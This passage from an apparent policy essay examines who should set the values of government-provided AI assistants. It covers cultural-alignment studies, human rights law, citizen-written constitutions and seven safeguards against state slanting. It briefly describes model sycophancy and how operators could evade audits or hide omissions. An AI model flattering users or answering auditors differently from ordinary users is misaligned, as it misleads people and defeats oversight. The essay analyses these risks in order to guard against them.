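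If opposition supporters distrust a national assistant, they may reject its accurate answers as well as its slanted ones. Government supporters would have less reason to reject either. The assistant might then widen the gap between the two groups even if it gave everyone the same answers. The experiment concerned party bias at an American company, so it supports this prediction only indirectly.

A government could also weaken the influence of ChatGPT or Claude without blocking either, by persuading its supporters that foreign assistants are biased against them. JD Vance's speech about progressive AI models may have had some of this effect on Republicans, whatever he intended.

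So far, people seem willing to accept AI from their government. GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* reports that 6,000 people in Malta signed up for the course within 48 hours. The identity check evidently did not put them off. But 46.5% of the population already used generative AI, and many of them knew the product on offer. The sign-ups may show trust in OpenAI or Microsoft more than in the state.

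Before the national launch, Malta's digital authority also trained elderly residents to introduce other older people in their parishes to the technology, instead of sending officials. The authority's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, said uptake was very good. People who learn about an assistant from a trusted neighbour may worry less about who supplies it, which would help a programme whether or not it was honest.

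In a South Korean survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, 68.5% wanted to use the national AI service to search for information and get answers to questions, while 38.6% wanted help with government support and public services. Most respondents therefore wanted to use it for the kind of question where a slanted answer is easiest to miss. The survey did not show whether they would believe what the assistant told them about the government.

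## Who should decide an assistant's values, and what could hold them to it

People who can't tell that an answer is slanted depend on whoever sets the assistant's values. The government, the supplier and the individual user all have some claim to set them, and international human rights law limits what governments may do with that power. None of these claims covers every question. For example, a ministry should decide how an assistant explains the ministry's pension rules, but that gives it no right to decide what citizens read about its critics.

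### The government and national values

Unlike an AI company, an elected government has a mandate from the people who will use the assistant, and they can vote that government out if they dislike the result. A government may also know its country better than a foreign supplier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for officials, lists what a model can get wrong without local knowledge, including case law, administrative rules, religious beliefs, taboos and regional customs.

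Surveys also support some tailoring, because models match some populations' opinions better than others'. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international opinion polls. Its answers were closer to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America than to opinion elsewhere. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians in the polls chose the economy.

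In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on a map of cultural values in 107 countries and territories. The models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones.

Newer research finds the same lean but casts doubt on the map's precision. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, including several from Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all fell in the half of the map associated with tolerance and self-expression. But for 42% of the combinations of model and question, random variation and changes of wording had a larger effect than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model about as far as some countries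 are from each other. A ministry can fairly conclude that these models lean Western, but it can't use the map to tell whether a particular model is closer to Portugal or Poland.

Correcting the lean is harder than finding it. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on 101 questions in seven languages. Asking in the local language moved three of the four models slightly further from the opinions of its speakers. Naming the country usually works better. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), it improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in the later models Tao tested. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar benefit in open-weight models, though the method failed for some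 countries.

Naming the country can also produce a caricature. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%. Only about 31% of Russians surveyed had chosen that answer, and 42% had said such sex was acceptable.

All these studies compare models with what people think, not with what their governments want, so a government can't use them to justify a flattering account of itself. Wedgwood and colleagues found that people's answers to questions about democracy and trust in institutions were among the hardest for models to match, and these are the subjects on which a government is most likely to disagree with its citizens. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions with countries' votes at the United Nations and found that even a domestic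 company's model doesn't necessarily share its government's position.

Public opinion would be the wrong standard for many answers, even if an assistant matched it perfectly. If 70% of citizens thought the jailed journalist deserved her sentence, that would not change the evidence at her trial.

A country's people also disagree with one another. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of ten recent models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how closely each person matched each model from 0 to 1. For each question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1, then averaged over all the questions. People in Sweden scored on average 0.09 higher than people in Bulgaria, a little under half a step on a question with five possible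 answers.

Across the population, richer and better-educated people matched the models more closely. Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, the largest shortfall of any social group, and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below it. Some of the questions concerned gender equality and same-sex couples, so Muslims' lower score may largely reflect conservative views on those subjects. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics raised this to 28% to 43%, leaving most of it unexplained. An assistant tuned to the average Bulgarian might suit Bulgaria's Muslims no better than the untuned version did.

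Winning an election also doesn't entitle a government to control what voters learn about it, because voters need independent information to judge their government. An unelected ruler lacks even an electoral mandate. National tailoring is therefore easiest to defend for language, law and customs, and hardest for answers about the people in power.

### The supplier and its defaults

Someone has to decide how a model behaves before any government or user receives it, and the supplier knows best how to do that. A supplier that sells the same product in a hundred countries also has a reason to resist any one government's demands. Maltese subscribers benefit from this because they get the same ChatGPT that OpenAI sells everywhere else.

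But users did not choose the supplier's values and may not know what they are. In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech assessed six leading systems and found that broad, vague company rules often unduly restricted speech (*That Violates My Policies*, 2025). Some of the models had become more open by April 2025. This was an improvement, but a company can still tighten its rules again without asking anyone.

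Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, add that companies design their models for use everywhere, without any one country's laws or democratic traditions in mind, and so are not fully accountable in any country. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), a draft for the organization's member governments, warns that dominant companies could undermine the rule of law if they alone decide what people can say and read. A supplier's independence is valuable when a government wants to hide something, but it is a weak basis for settling disputes over, say, abortion or immigration for a whole country.

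### The user and personal settings

If a country's citizens disagree about what values an assistant should have, each citizen could choose the values of their own assistant. A religious user could ask for advice that respects her faith, and her secular neighbour could ask for different advice. Neither would have to accept the average opinion of their country or of a company's staff. Adults already choose their own newspapers and friends, and on most questions their choice of an assistant's values harms nobody.

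But people may choose to hear that they are right. The Council of Europe's draft describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users, and warns of an "audience of one" in which everyone receives different information and people no longer agree on basic facts. A government supporter who asked for reassurance about the journalist's trial would get it, and so would the journalist's critics and friends. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a collection of people's preferences for training models, argues for representing diverse preferences but does not recommend that models follow every one.

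Users could reasonably control the language, tone and length of an assistant's answers, and the moral outlook behind its personal advice. They should also be able to ask for the best case for one side of a dispute. But when a user asks what happened at a trial, her political preferences should not change which evidence the assistant reports.

### Human rights law and the Article 19 test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to seek, receive and share information. The United Nations adopted it in 1966, decades before any government gave its population an AI assistant, so no government could have shaped it to suit its own assistant. It also protects individuals, including those the majority dislikes. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* page, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report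 in June 2026 that clarifies states' human rights obligations throughout the life of an AI system.

Under Article 19 of the covenant, a state may restrict expression only if it passes a three-part test, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains:

- **Legality.** A public law must set out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
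- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity.** The state must identify a specific threat and show a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression. The restriction must also be proportionate and the least intrusive one that would work.

Suppose a government asks its supplier to make the assistant answer in the local dialect. If users can still choose another language, this restricts nobody and so does not fail the necessity test. A ban on answers in a minority's language would be a restriction. In a Canadian case, the committee considered a ban on advertising in one language that was meant to protect another. It concluded that such a ban fails the necessity test if the state could protect the second language without restricting expression. Likewise, a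 government that wants to support a dialect can pay for better training data without banning answers in other languages.

The government might ask the supplier to leave out criticism of the ruler. If an official asks privately, the request fails the legality test because no public law authorizes it. If the government passes a law first, it could claim to be protecting the ruler's reputation or public order. But the committee holds that even heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, and that a state may not ban material from an information system merely because it criticizes the government. The state would also have to show how a particular answer threatened someone, and a general fear that people might think less of the ruler would not be enough.

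A narrower request might be acceptable. For example, if a law protected child witnesses' identities and a child had testified about the hospital deaths, the assistant could leave out the child's name and still report the testimony.

A government could fairly argue that a chatbot that only explained official services was its own publication and, like a ministry's leaflet, didn't have to quote the opposition. But people use a general assistant much as they use a search engine, and the committee applies Article 19 to restrictions on search engines. It also expects states to guarantee the editorial freedom of the public broadcasters they fund.

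According to the Council of Europe's draft, lawyers are still debating whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression, and the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on a case about generative AI. An argument based on the citizen's right to receive information is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has a right to speak.

The covenant has two larger weaknesses. It binds only the states that have joined it, which leaves out Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as China, which signed but never ratified it. It also gives no guidance on how to write an answer within the limits it sets. For example, it can prohibit a state from making an assistant hide criticism of a tax plan, but it doesn't settle how much of the answer that criticism should take up.

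### Rules that citizens help to write

A population can also influence an assistant's values without leaving the task to ministers. One way to do this uses Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles, called a "constitution". The model first revises its own answers to fit the principles. AI feedback based on those principles then replaces some or all of the human ratings otherwise used in training.

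In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles from the public. According to *C3AI* (2025), they used a voting system to collect guidelines for AI behaviour and selected some based on the votes. They then grouped and rewrote these by hand to form a constitution, trained a model on it and evaluated the result.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's own constitution, but objects that the procedure amounts to majority rule. The researchers also had some power, because they rewrote the public's statements. *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows each principle in its constitution.

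*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a public language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. For controversial subjects, its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles that draws on national traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Only afterwards did they survey 163 Swiss residents about it. Average agreement with the articles was 97.3% among people who gave an opinion, and about 91% when neutral and unsure answers were included in the total.

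Agreement is this high partly because the articles are so general. Few people would object to accurate answers or respectful communication, but people who support both could still disagree about how an assistant should describe a referendum on immigration. The developers plan to open the charter to wider public participation.

Apertus also shows how much a model's values can depend on the way developers train it to follow a charter. The developers used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and trained Apertus on the scores. To check the scoring, they had Qwen make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the scores fell. This test could show that Qwen gave poor answers lower scores, but not whether its scoring had a political slant. If Qwen gave low scores to frank answers about Taiwan, for example,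 Apertus could have learned a Chinese company's caution despite its Swiss charter. There is no evidence that this happened, and outsiders can check because the developers have published their work.

Beltoft and colleagues, who use Denmark as their example, try to solve the problem of majority rule by keeping disagreements in the text. Under their proposal, a deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version alongside the main one, with a record of who proposed it and why. The same people would draft both versions, so that nobody could weaken the minority's case by writing it badly. Readers could also see from the record if one group kept losing.

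They also simulated attempts to corrupt the process. The constitution remained stable when half the participating citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the deliberative body's members acted in good faith. A government that wanted to control the result would therefore do better to choose that body's members than to flood the public consultation.

Other developers have begun to borrow public constitutions. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model meant for countries that want control over their own AI. Its developers trained it to follow a constitution from the Public AI project, which is open to public contributions and debate. They don't claim the model always follows it.

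### Seven safeguards and how a state could defeat them

Whoever writes the rules, citizens need some way to make the government and the supplier follow them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Several competing suppliers | One company's caution decides everyone's answers | Put the same pressure on all of them |
| A legal, uncensored alternative | The national assistant becomes the only source | Make the alternative slow or expensive |
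| An open, fully documented model | The training hides a slant | Run an altered copy |
| Published system prompts | Operators give the model secret instructions | Use post-training or a filter instead |
| Visible notices of omissions | A partial answer looks complete | Ban the notices |
| Independent audits | A slant goes unnoticed because each user sees only her own answers | Choose the auditor or block publication |
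| A board at arm's length from ministers | Politicians edit the answers | Appoint loyal members or cut the budget |

South Korea's three consortia give people a choice. If one assistant refuses to discuss the president, a user can try another, and journalists can compare all three. But the same ministry supports and reviews all of them, so they could all become cautious for the same reason. In a Facebook post that ETNews reported in July 2026, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, wrote that the state should neither produce AI nor control it, and should withdraw once the market can manage alone. If the government keeps to this, competition will protect users better after the subsidies end than it does now.

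Allowing a legal alternative requires almost nothing of a government, and it limits how much damage a slanted assistant can do. But the Beijing experiment with free internet access suggests that most people may never use the alternative. A government could also make the national assistant hard to avoid by closing the offices and websites that offer the same services.

Apertus's developers have published more than most, including the model's weights, its training code, scripts that reproduce its training data, and copies of the model from earlier stages of training. Many companies release a model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can test the model but can't find out why it answers as it does. With Apertus, an auditor who found a slanted answer could look for its source in the data and check when in the training it first appeared.

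However, publishing a model doesn't prove that a national app runs it. A ministry could download Apertus, retrain it on official statements and keep the name, or leave the model unchanged and add a filter. Auditors would have to ask the app and the original model the same questions and compare the answers.

The Apertus developers also published a recommended system prompt, which includes a summary of the charter. Publishing a prompt makes it embarrassing to include a crude instruction, such as one to praise the president. A government that wanted the same effect would have to use a less visible method, which would take more time and involve more people.

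Notices of omissions, like those OpenAI has promised for ChatGPT, would help citizens more directly because they appear in the answer itself. The Human Rights Committee already expects authorities that refuse a request for official information to give reasons and provide a way to appeal. A national assistant could do the same by naming the law behind each omission and linking to a complaint form. A state could prevent such notices by law, or by training the model to omit things without one. It could also attach a vague notice to so many answers that people stopped reading the notices.

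Audits would catch some of these tricks. The Council of Europe's draft recommends national observatories with independent experts, permanent testing facilities, secure funding and a duty to publish their findings promptly. It also suggests involving civil society in checking AI systems that governments buy. A government could still appoint friendly experts or restrict their questions to harmless subjects. An operator that recognized the auditors' accounts could give them better answers than other users get, so auditors should also test through ordinary accounts. They would also need to word each question in several ways, or the government could dismiss an unwelcome result as noise.

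Public broadcasting is the closest model for a board. The board, instead of a minister, would approve the system prompt, the filters and the choice of AI model, and ministers would have to make any request to it in writing. The Human Rights Committee expects states to fund public broadcasters without undermining their independence, and has raised this subject with Moldova.

Broadcasters have a mixed record of independence from government. Li and colleagues classed some state media as editorially independent, so publicly funded media can be independent, but this is little evidence of how often independence survives a government that wants to end it. Governments can also use money to put pressure on critics, as Viktor Orbán's did when it withheld advertising from critical radio stations. An assistant's board would be at least as vulnerable to financial pressure, because a model needs expensive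 processors every day. The board would be safer if parliament fixed its budget for several years and its members' terms ended at different times, so that no single government could replace them all at once.

These safeguards work better together. If a minister asked for a gentler account of the journalist's trial, the board could refuse and publish the request. If the board gave in, auditors could find the change by comparing the assistant with a published model, and citizens could read their report and switch to another assistant. Each step depends on people who can defy the government without going to prison. A ruler who controls the courts, the press and the internet could defeat all seven safeguards, and would probably never adopt them. An elected government has a selfish reason to adopt them, since it will one day be in opposition and its rivals will control the assistant.
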